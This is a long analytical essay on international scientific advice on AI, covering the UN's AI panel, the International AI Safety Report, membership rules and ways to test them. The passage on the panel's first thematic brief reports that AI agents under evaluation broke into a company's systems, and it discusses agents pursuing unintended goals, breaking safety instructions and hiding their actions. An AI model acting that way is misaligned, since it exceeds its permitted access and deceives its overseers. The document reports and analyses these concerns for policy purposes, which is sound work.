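Pouget and colleagues think agreeing on a text has political value in itself, because the officials involved also work on AI policy at home and in other international talks. Brookings puts more weight on speed and argues that like-minded groups can lay the basis for wider agreements later. For example, the G20 based its AI principles on those the OECD adopted in 2019. But principles are easier to extend to new countries than findings about risk, which a government outside the group may suspect of serving its rivals.

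Seeking consensus may also weaken a report where governments most need it. Bommasani notes a criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement favours outcomes scientists can estimate numerically and can play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a text that every government had approved might be least useful on the dangers that led Suleyman and Schmidt to call for a panel.

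Governments also disagree about whether a report should cover AI's benefits. Many care more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, and Pouget and colleagues include China and France among them. Ireland's representative on the British-led report's advisory panel recorded a concern that the report's tone was "excessively negative". Widening the scope could attract these countries, but it gives governments more to argue about, and Britain and the United States might worry that the discussion of risk was being diluted. It also requires members who know about health, farming, education and labour markets, whereas a report on risks alone can rely mainly on specialists in AI, security and biology.

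A wider scope makes it easier to include states with few AI researchers. A doctor in Senegal can judge whether a language model gives sound medical advice in Wolof without knowing how to train one. States like Senegal could also help set the questions, as Pouget and colleagues intend for the UN report. They would still have little influence over findings about the most advanced systems, because even specialists outside the companies that build them often lack the data.

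### Where the comparison with the IPCC breaks down

The best argument for the IPCC comparison is that governments need a shared account of a problem before they can deal with it together. Climate scientists have produced one even though governments have very different interests. But AI differs from climate science in how fast the subject changes, who holds the evidence and who employs the scientists.

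Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would fall a thousandfold during a six-year IPCC cycle and about threefold in one year. Scientists working on a six-year cycle might correctly find that only a few rich companies could build a system with some dangerous ability, but the finding could be wrong by the time governments approved it. A yearly report would be much less likely to go out of date this way, though it could still miss an important development by months.

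Companies hold much of the newest evidence about AI, including safety test results, records of how people use the systems and signs of harm. Climate scientists, by contrast, can usually work from published research and measurements that public agencies share. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect the companies' evidence, remove sensitive details and pass it to scientists. They think AI safety institutes could do this, and that reporting requirements and some legal protection would encourage companies to be accurate.

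The Montreal Protocol's technology panel is a better precedent for an AI panel than the IPCC, because it also needed information that companies held. From the start, though, an AI panel with industry members would face the problem that arose over methyl bromide, since a finding that one kind of model is dangerous could cost its developer a lot of money. As with the chemicals panel, it would be safer not to give company staff a vote on the conclusions.

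The IPCC does not pay its authors, most of whom have salaries from universities or public research institutes. Many leading AI researchers work for the companies whose products a panel would assess, and some academics depend on those companies for grants or computing power. Five of the eleven people who wrote the Commission on Frontier AI proposal were employees or contractors of Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They recommended choosing experts at the cutting edge of the technology, which would favour people in similar jobs. Their ties to these companies show how hard it would be to fill a panel with people who understand the newest systems and have no financial interest in them, though they do not make the proposal wrong.

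Unpaid service makes this worse, as it does on the ozone panels. An AI panel could partly correct this by paying universities for their researchers' time.

### Protecting a body from governments and developers

Jackson, Raman and colleagues returned to the IPCC comparison in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. The workshop was about risk models, which estimate how likely AI is to cause particular harms and how bad those harms would be. Participants liked the idea of a body that would compare models from independent teams, as the IPCC does for climate. Governments could have more confidence in results that were similar across models with different assumptions, and where results differed, the comparison would show which assumptions mattered most.

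But Jackson and colleagues believe that governments have pressed the IPCC towards cautious estimates, and expect AI developers and their governments to put the same pressure on an international AI body. They leave open how to protect it from this pressure without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation. The workshop expected a small specialist group to be more effective but to have trouble winning trust or getting the information it needed.

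Some of the workshop participants' other suggestions would help against pressure from developers. A neutral organisation, outside government and industry, could collect reports of dangerous incidents, as NASA does for aviation safety. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit that developer. Assigning evaluators at random would stop a company from choosing a friendly one. Participants also supported publishing general findings while limiting sensitive details to trusted technical bodies. Withholding details that could help an attacker is sensible, but countries with few specialists would probably have the least access to them and so have to take the most on trust.

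These measures would do little to stop governments from interfering. Rules from other fields would help more, such as long, non-renewable terms for members, publication dates that governments cannot postpone, and a right for states to comment on a report but not to change it. Workshop participants also wanted important events, such as the release of a much more capable model, to trigger updates. If the scientists could decide which events qualified, no government could delay an update by withholding consent.

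The budget needs similar protection. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. If all 47 GPAI members paid the €20,000 it asks of new members, they would raise less than €1 million. Guaranteed funding would help a body keep its staff, which GPAI struggled to do. It would also make it harder for a government to punish an unwelcome report by withholding its next contribution.

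## How the scientific bodies on AI were staffed and what they produced

Governments now have two scientific bodies on AI, much as Pouget and colleagues suggested. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, has a chair, a team of scientists who write it and advisers from about 30 countries. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Governments do not approve the text of either body's reports. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the first body and co-chairs the second, so if both report the same finding, they may not have reached it independently.

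### The UN panel's rules

The UN General Assembly set out the panel's rules in resolution 79/325. The resolution fixed the number of seats, barred UN employees, and allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, one of whom must be from a developing country and the other from a developed country. They may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

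Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, including professional and personal ones, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not specify who checks the disclosures, whether the public can read them, or when a member must stay out of a discussion.

The co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. They also present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created as a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel at the session that opens in September 2027, about halfway through the members' terms.

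Governments also limited the panel to non-military uses of AI, which Guterres seemed to overlook when he presented the nominees. When a reporter asked him about AI in Gaza, he replied that the panel should clarify which technologies were available and how people were using them, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. The panel has interpreted its mandate more strictly, and its first report leaves out military AI and military-related misuse of chemistry and biology.

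### What each side won in the negotiation

Developing countries asked for a light link between the panel and governments but did not get one. Oweke, who negotiated for 134 of them, recalls in his Council on Foreign Relations article that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the panel. The table compares the UN General Assembly's draft of June 2025 with the resolution it adopted that August.

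| Subject | June draft | August resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Encourages candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts | Requires candidates to disclose "all conflicts of interest" |
| Members per nationality or affiliation | No limit | Two |
| UN employees | No rule | Not eligible |
| Nominations to consider | Those from states and others | Those from states |
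| Meetings with the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public |
| Future of the panel | The Assembly must review it | The Assembly may decide whether to continue it |

Developing countries gained a second yearly meeting with the co-chairs and a clause requiring the Secretary-General to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. He had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees but did not have to choose any of them. Richer states got what mattered most to them, because no government has a right to see a draft or vote on a report.

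The two sides agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies and of the UN itself. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for donors' money, and that some lobby governments for a bigger role or interpret the rules to suit themselves. Governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, so they asked for support from across the UN system. But the resolution was worded loosely enough to let that office coordinate the secretariat, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it now does so with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO.

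The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. No government, including the United States, insisted on one.

### From applicants to members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew applicants from more than 140 countries. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the digital office, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed the applicants. On 4 February 2026, Guterres put forward 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The table sorts the nationalities on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page by regional group, with Türkiye and the United States in the Western group.

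| Regional group | States | Seats | States per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 1.9 |

If seats had been allocated in proportion to the number of states in each regional group, the Western group would have six. But the resolution also made outstanding expertise a criterion, and most leading AI researchers work in China and a few rich countries. A list that ignored geography would probably have been even more lopsided.

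Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Eight hold posts at American universities, but only two of them are listed as American. The others are from Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Half of the eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America. People who work abroad often know both places well, but the panel draws on fewer research communities than its 37 nationalities suggest.

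The members' professions vary more than is usual on a technical panel. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, is a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The members also include computer scientists, a philosopher, a physician, a physicist who studies space radiation, a scholar of children's rights online and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

Four members work mainly for large American technology companies: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence with these four on it, and points out that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' research. Among the other members, Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Andrei Neznamov is a managing director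 at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops its own language models. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The limit of two members per affiliation does little about this because it applies to each employer and not to the industry as a whole, so 20 companies could in theory fill all 40 seats.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to 2. The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. Most American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

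Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

The panel cannot set rules or even recommend them, so the worry about its authority seems misplaced. The worry about authoritarian influence is more reasonable, but only three of the 40 members are Chinese or Russian. The panel's first report also warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", so members from authoritarian countries did not keep that subject out. Lovelace's complaint about transparency is harder to answer. The UN published its selection criteria and the members' names, but outsiders cannot tell why these 40 people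 were chosen over more than 2,500 others.

Ukraine was concerned about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Neznamov is the only Russian on the panel, and his employer is under Western sanctions. Because the Assembly voted on a single list, Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without also withholding support from the other 39.

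### Six weeks to write a report

The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Ressa that day. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before publishing a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters that they had written it in "about a month and a half", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. Members are unpaid. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with the drafting, and nine officials from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs.

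The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 386 references and covers seven areas, from AI research to child safety. The panel found that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It also found that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Governments face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", because by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

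The panel's wide membership probably helped it notice problems that specialists in advanced AI might have left out. One example is machine translation errors in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. These errors have turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and led to a patient being told that the intravenous antibiotics they had received were insecticides.

The members also listed seven subjects on which they could not draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much it helps people outside governments make biological weapons. Such a list is useful to ministers, who could otherwise easily assume that there is little to worry about when the members say nothing about a subject.

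The panel has been less open about disagreements among its own members, although it says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. According to a disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That conflicts with the disclaimer, because members who all agreed on the minimum could have endorsed every point. Readers cannot tell which statements some members rejected, or how many did so. In the disclaimer, the panel also describes the agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous", a slip that suggests how little time it had.

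Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked why the panel had made no recommendations. The American government had just let Anthropic restore two AI models after an 18-day ban, and an Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that policy advice would politicise the panel and make its evidence less trustworthy. He mentioned the disputes over IPCC summaries and said people who had seen them had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

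The members called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks among governments, AI developers and scientists. That is close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which hosts the panel.

### The first thematic brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that can plan and act on its own to reach a goal. The panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September, was about the break-in.

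In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said researchers had warned about this combination for years, and that it had occurred that summer in a real system, not just in a laboratory. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

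In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs. It was able to change its plans within weeks because it did not need governments to agree. The workshop on AI risk models wanted scientists to have roughly this freedom when an important event calls for an update.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced the brief quickly, which reduced quality control. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel published this one as an "advance unedited version" in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York. An assessment of a single recent incident also has little independent research to draw on. The panel can return to the subject in its next annual report, which it plans to finish for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary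 Report* page.

### Is the panel independent?

A week after the preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They wrote that they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but that the public had little to rely on except the members' reputations. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism came from someone who wanted it to succeed.

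The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from the technology industry. It did not publish the amounts or any conditions. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public. Naming the donors arguably meets that requirement, but does not show how much the panel depends on each of them. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, also receives money from the Omidyar Network and said so below the article.

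The panel had also not published its members' declarations of interest, which readers might want because the report mentions products of three companies whose employees sit on the panel. The summary's first example of AI's benefits to science is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system. A passage on open AI models praises Meta's Llama family and lists Sberbank's GigaChat, and the report includes Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference among the places where developers and governments already talk. Each mention is defensible, and any fair account would include AlphaFold, but readers cannot check whether the companies' employees wrote these passages or stayed out of the discussion.

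Tucker and colleagues suggested a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside. They also wanted the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, summaries of its meetings, and its replies to outside experts. These requests are sensible, and the panel could meet most of them without asking governments. But publishing a summary of every meeting might be a mistake if it makes members from authoritarian countries less willing to speak.

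Some other criticisms have partial answers. The critics were unsure whether governments could filter the panel's reports, but the resolution does not give them that power, and the UN says it does not review or approve the findings. The critics also wanted the scientists kept separate from the digital office, which has its own policy goals. According to a footnote in the report, the drafting staff take instructions on content from the panel and are administratively part of the United Nations University. This protects the text fairly well, though the digital office still handles the panel's fundraising, logistics and publicity.

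The critics also thought it inconsistent to warn about developers assessing their own systems and then rely on evidence from developers. Their example was an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. It is a weak example, because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The larger point is fair, but the panel cannot solve the problem alone. As Ressa told reporters, developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and "everyone else gets what they choose to share".

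In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared donor is a much weaker conflict than a salary from the company. Some philanthropists who invested early in these companies also pay for research into the dangers of AI, so it is hard to find a senior safety researcher with no such connection. This is another reason to publish the declarations, because a tie that a member could have listed looks worse than it is when a journalist discovers it.

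### Whether the panel looks at the right problems

Tucker and colleagues also complained that the July report gave most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the best-known members study. The report's contents only partly support this. Of the eight general findings in its second chapter, two concern the growing abilities of AI systems and agents, while four deal with unequal access, the concentration of power and what poorer countries need to benefit. The panel's publicity had a different emphasis, with its web page describing the report's "central warning" as the failure of safeguards to keep pace with AI's abilities. Governments are more likely to remember the press release than the second chapter, so the critics are right that somebody should explain how the panel ranks its subjects.

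In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objected that the panel defined AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build them. He traced this tendency through policy definitions since 2019. The OECD's definition from that year, for example, referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023. Salvaggio acknowledged that the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Bengio made the same point at the launch, describing AI as something "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". The definition may still matter, because officials who draft laws often copy definitions without the rest of the report.

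The dispute sharpened over the thematic brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They asked why it had chosen this incident over others, and thought it had sidelined legal liability, a well-tried remedy. The panel had acknowledged the neglect of basic security, and one member, Qinghua Lu, recommended learning from incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. But the title and most of the press release are about losing control of AI.

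Both explanations of the incident can be true, but they lead to different policies. If OpenAI was careless, governments could make companies pay for the damage. If training tends to produce agents with goals of their own, even a careful company could have a similar accident, and fines would not be enough. A panel could set out this disagreement for governments, with the evidence for each side. The disagreement raises legal as well as scientific questions, and the panel's members have much more expertise in computer science than in law.

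### How the International AI Safety Report works

The British-led report has a much simpler structure. Bengio and the independent experts he leads have full discretion over its content. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts but does not approve them. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

The team published an interim report in May 2024, about six months after the summit that led to it, and the first full edition in January 2025. A year between reports turned out to be too long, so the team issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025. The second full edition came out in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, and it focuses on new risks from the most capable general-purpose systems.

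Under the British arrangement, staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have commented on drafts, as have reviewers from universities and civil society groups. The UN panel instead gives four company employees full membership, and it had consulted few outsiders before its first report. The British arrangement seems safer because it gives the writers access to what the companies know without giving the companies a say in the conclusions.

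The main weakness of the International AI Safety Report is that it depends heavily on one host government and one chair. No rule limits how long Yoshua Bengio can serve as chair, and no outside body elects him or chooses the writers. A different British government could end the project by withdrawing its support. By contrast, the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members, who then elected their own co-chairs.

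| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| People responsible for the text | Chair and a writing team | 40 members |
| Who chooses them | Host government chose the chair | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Role of governments before publication | Their nominees comment on drafts | Co-chairs hear their views |
| Role of company staff | Mostly reviewers | Four are full members |
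| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Time to first report | About six months | About four months |

Both bodies work far faster than the IPCC, and the UN panel was the faster of the two. But the safety report had a longer period of outside review and could build on its earlier editions. The UN panel cites the safety report several times, so it was fast partly because Bengio's other team had already done some of the work.

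The people who decide what the text says are drawn from a wider range on the UN panel than on the safety report, and this is where range matters most. Most of the safety report's range is among its advisers, who represent many countries but can only suggest changes. This difference matters more for questions such as whether AI helps a clinic in Uganda than for technical ones, such as whether AI models can recognise a safety test.

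The safety report is better at showing disagreement. It can describe a dispute and give the reasons on each side because its 100 contributors do not all have to accept each sentence. The adviser from Ireland, who found the tone too negative, also put his objection on record. The UN panel's members could record disagreements too, since the resolution does not require them to agree.

### The missing American name

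An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 safety report, but the 2026 list includes no one from the United States. Bengio told *TIME* that the US government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason.

The United States may have disliked something in the text, but a broader change in policy is the more likely explanation. In January 2026 it completed its withdrawal from the WHO and announced that it would leave dozens of other international bodies, including the IPCC. Its officials had also become openly hostile to international work on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The safety report does not assert such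 control, and neither does the UN panel that the United States voted against nine days after the report was published.

The immediate damage was small because both bodies consist of individuals. American researchers still worked on the safety report, and Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer still sit on the UN panel. If the American government had held the seats, they would now be empty. The lasting harm may be to the bodies' access to evidence. Most leading AI companies are American, and a government that supported the two bodies could press those companies to share test results.

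Other governments have been friendlier. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Bengio described autonomous agents as a key emerging risk at a session on the safety report during India's AI summit in February 2026. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in the audience. The UN panel devoted its first brief to autonomous agents seven months later.

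China backed the safety report and voted for the UN panel. Its state news agency, Xinhua, covered the July release at length and without criticism in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), which quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm. Within days, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). But a report without recommendations puts no pressure on governments to act, so welcoming one is an easy way for China to look more cooperative than the United States.

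## Testing whether a membership rule works

At the session that opens in September 2027, the UN General Assembly may decide whether to keep its AI panel. Delegates will have opinions about several of the panel's reports by then, but a good report doesn't prove that governments chose the right membership rule, because a panel chosen under another rule might have written one just as good. Testing the rule requires estimating what the advice would have been like if governments had filled the seats differently.

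Nobody can observe the panel that a different membership rule would have produced, so researchers compare the few bodies that exist. In *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics*, Haas (2018) counted just over 32 international science panels on the environment, and 140 global environmental assessments since 1977. He also found very little empirical work on what makes people regard such bodies as legitimate.

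### What the comparisons found

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) describes a research programme on why governments act on some assessments and ignore others. The researchers at first expected this to depend on what the reports said and how close their authors were to the negotiators. After a first round of cases, they concluded that the report mattered less than the contact between scientists, officials and other users before and after it appeared. They also arrived at the three criteria of credibility, relevance and legitimacy.

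The second round produced nine case studies, three of which bear closely on membership. Liliana Andonova compared how Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank. She traced the difference to how the assessors worked, from collecting data to writing the final report. Stacy VanDeveer found that assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe mainly because the region's politics changed, not because the assessments did. Noelle Eckley Selin examined assessments that dealt with long-lived pollutants in Europe and North America but still strongly influenced worldwide negotiations.

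Clark and colleagues say they were exploring propositions, not testing hypotheses. They chose their nine cases to widen their understanding, so the cases are not a representative sample.

The 2003 article by Cash, Clark and others that made those criteria standard drew on a broader base of more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on eruption warnings. Even so, the theory that advice must be strong enough on all three criteria is hard to refute, because Cash and colleagues do not say where the thresholds are and expect them to vary between issues and over time. If governments ignore a report, a researcher can always conclude afterwards that it fell short on one of the criteria. A real test would have to measure all three before anyone knew whether governments would use the advice.

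Two other studies deal more directly with who sits on a body, and they seem to disagree. In *Organized Science, Usable Knowledge and Multilateral Environmental Governance* (2011), Peter Haas and Casey Stevens examined more than 30 environmental treaty systems with scientific bodies and argued that advice is stronger when states do not choose the scientists. In *Institutions for scientific advice* (2002), Frank Biermann found that developing countries' participation in an assessment affects whether they accept it.

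Biermann's main example was India, where global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence than in richer countries. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, objected that an American institute's ranking of countries by greenhouse gas emissions treated methane from poor farmers' rice fields much like carbon dioxide from rich people's cars. Indian critics did not necessarily doubt the measurements. An Indian co-author would probably have raised the objection before publication. But a seat on a panel would not have changed the low priority the Indian government gave to global environmental problems.

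### Whether the findings really conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Haas and Stevens examined whether science changes what governments as a whole understand and do, while Biermann examined whether particular governments accept an assessment, often one they had no part in. A panel could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

A country's scientists can also participate without being nominated by their government. The UN Secretary-General could appoint an Indian scientist whom the Indian government had not proposed, which would satisfy Haas and Stevens and might satisfy Biermann too. The two claims conflict only if a government trusts nobody but its own nominees, as some governments seem to. Treyer, Billé and colleagues (2012), in *Powerful International Science–Policy Interfaces for Sustainable Development*, generally favour independence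 but accept that governments may have to designate the experts in some negotiations.

The ozone treaty fits poorly with a strict version of the claim by Haas and Stevens. Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) reviewed six environmental regimes, four global and two regional, in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*. Ozone was the only global regime in which decisions followed the scientific advice, yet governments nominate and appoint the members of the treaty's technology panel. The pollutant assessments that Selin studied also fit poorly with a strict version of Biermann's claim, because the region they covered included no developing countries.

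Andresen and colleagues suggest that scientists need autonomy while they produce knowledge, and that governments need to be involved when others turn it into advice. They add that rich countries tend to value autonomous science for its own sake, while many developing countries see it as science by the North for the North and want political control at the end of the process. If that is right, no membership rule can score equally well with all governments, and an average score would hide the most useful information, which is how the two groups differ.

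They also conclude that a committee's design matters but is "seldom decisive". fteval's *Governing with Evidence* (2026), a collection mostly about national advisory councils, similarly concludes from different evidence that neither maximum autonomy nor close ties to politicians guarantee that advice has an effect.

Membership may also affect a panel's influence for reasons that have little to do with who appoints the members. Rietig (2014), in *'Neutral' experts?*, found that expert input was more useful to government representatives in the climate talks of 2009 to 2011 if the experts had deep knowledge, long involvement in the subject and good networks, and if they approached the negotiators themselves. A panel that replaces its members every three years may therefore lose some influence, even if the turnover protects its independence.

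### Surveys and experiments

Most of the studies above rely on documents and interviews, often years after the event. Surveys and experiments can better isolate the effect of membership, though their subjects are usually ordinary citizens rather than governments.

Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that about 78 per cent considered scientists qualified to do high-impact research, but only 42 per cent thought scientists paid attention to other people's views. The survey did not cover international panels, but it suggests that people would at first find a panel made up only of eminent scientists more credible than legitimate.

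Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo came closer to testing a membership rule in an experiment they reported in 2019. Americans read about a legislative committee that was deciding on sexual harassment policy and was either all male or half women. Readers considered the balanced committee more legitimate, and the difference was greatest when the committee decided against women's interests. The balanced committee gained approval without making a better decision, so a change in membership could make an advisory panel more acceptable while its advice stayed the same or got worse.

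Anthony Patt, who wrote the Zimbabwean case study for Clark and colleagues, later measured behaviour as well as opinion. In 2005 he and two co-authors reported that farmers who had attended a short workshop on seasonal rainfall forecasts were more likely to use the forecasts than farmers who had heard them in other ways. Farmers who said they had adapted their planting also had better harvests, which suggests that using the forecasts helped. But unlike a farmer deciding what to plant, a minister who believes a report on AI still has to persuade a cabinet.

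### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose governments followed the advice of 12 out of 16 limited panels and 8 out of 16 open bodies. Even if the membership rule made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 27 per cent of the time. With only about 32 panels in the world to compare, a researcher could easily miss a real effect or report one that does not exist.

A more serious problem is that some bodies have easier subjects. Ozone loss was much easier to address than climate change, which affects nearly the whole economy. Treyer and colleagues point out that the usual models of success, acid rain and ozone, were problems for which technical solutions already seemed available. Biodiversity illustrates this because scientists agree about it as much as they do about ozone, yet Andresen and colleagues found that governments mostly did not follow the advice on biodiversity.

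This matters more because governments don't assign membership rules at random, but tend to give scientists more autonomy on issues where governments have less to argue about. The table uses invented figures for 20 bodies to show how much this could mislead. In the table, governments follow the advice 80 per cent of the time on easy problems and 20 per cent on hard ones, whatever the membership rule.

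| Type of body | Bodies with easy problems | Bodies with hard problems | Advice followed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited panel | 8 | 2 | 68% |
| Open body | 2 | 8 | 32% |

Limited panels appear more than twice as successful, although the membership rule has no effect. Comparing only bodies with similar problems would remove this false difference, but it would leave very few bodies in each group. People also disagree about which problems were easy, and they may call a problem easy because governments solved it.

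Studying one body before and after a reform avoids some of this, but governments rarely change one thing at a time, as the history of the desertification treaty shows. Pia Kohler, in *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance*, asks whether that treaty could have developed the idea of land degradation neutrality without its new institution, and how much longer farmers would have used the pesticide endosulfan without the Stockholm Convention's committee. These are the right questions, but the historical record can't answer them conclusively.

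A deliberate trial would be a better test. An organiser could give the same question and documents to two groups, one nominated by governments and one recruited through an open call, and ask outside reviewers to judge the answers without knowing which group wrote each one. Repeating this with ten or twenty small questions would cost much less than creating a permanent body. The trial would measure the quality of the advice fairly well, but not whether governments would accept it when something was at stake.

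The body could also draw lots for the last few seats among equally qualified candidates. Over several rounds, researchers could compare how governments treated the reports when their candidate won a seat and when their candidate lost the draw. Because chance would decide who got the seats, easier problems or friendlier governments could not explain a difference in treatment. Governments may dislike lotteries, but they already accept rotation within regional groups, which has as little to do with merit.

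### Four checks

Most organisers will have neither a trial nor a lottery. They can still collect a few figures from the start, ideally including some from before a change in membership, and decide in advance what would count as failure. The thresholds below are judgement calls.

| What it tests | What to measure | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Serious errors in a random sample of findings | An error overturns a main finding, or authors ignored a reviewer who had pointed it out |
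| Fairness | Each group's share of speaking or drafting | A group's share of the seats is more than twice its share of the work |
| Use | Government decisions that cite the advice | Only governments that already agreed cite it, and none can name a decision it changed |
| Speed | Time from question to answer | The answer arrives after the decision |

The sample of findings has to be random because a famous report attracts more critics, who will find more of its mistakes. It also has to be fairly large. If reviewers check 100 findings and discover no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or about 30 serious errors in a report with a thousand findings.

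A test of fairness could compare members by region, discipline or type of employer. An organiser who looks only at regions might not notice that company scientists draft most of the text. Low figures may reflect exclusion, but members may also say little because they do not know the subject or already like the text. Asking quiet members in private would help to distinguish these reasons.

Citations are the easiest figure to collect but also the easiest to misread. *Public advocates, private advisors*, a study of the American president's science council, notes that officials can use committees to legitimise policies they have already proposed, or to take the blame for unpopular ones. A government that cites a report to support an existing plan may not have learned anything from it. A citation means more when the finding was inconvenient for the government, or when the government relies on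 the work of a panel that included none of its nationals.

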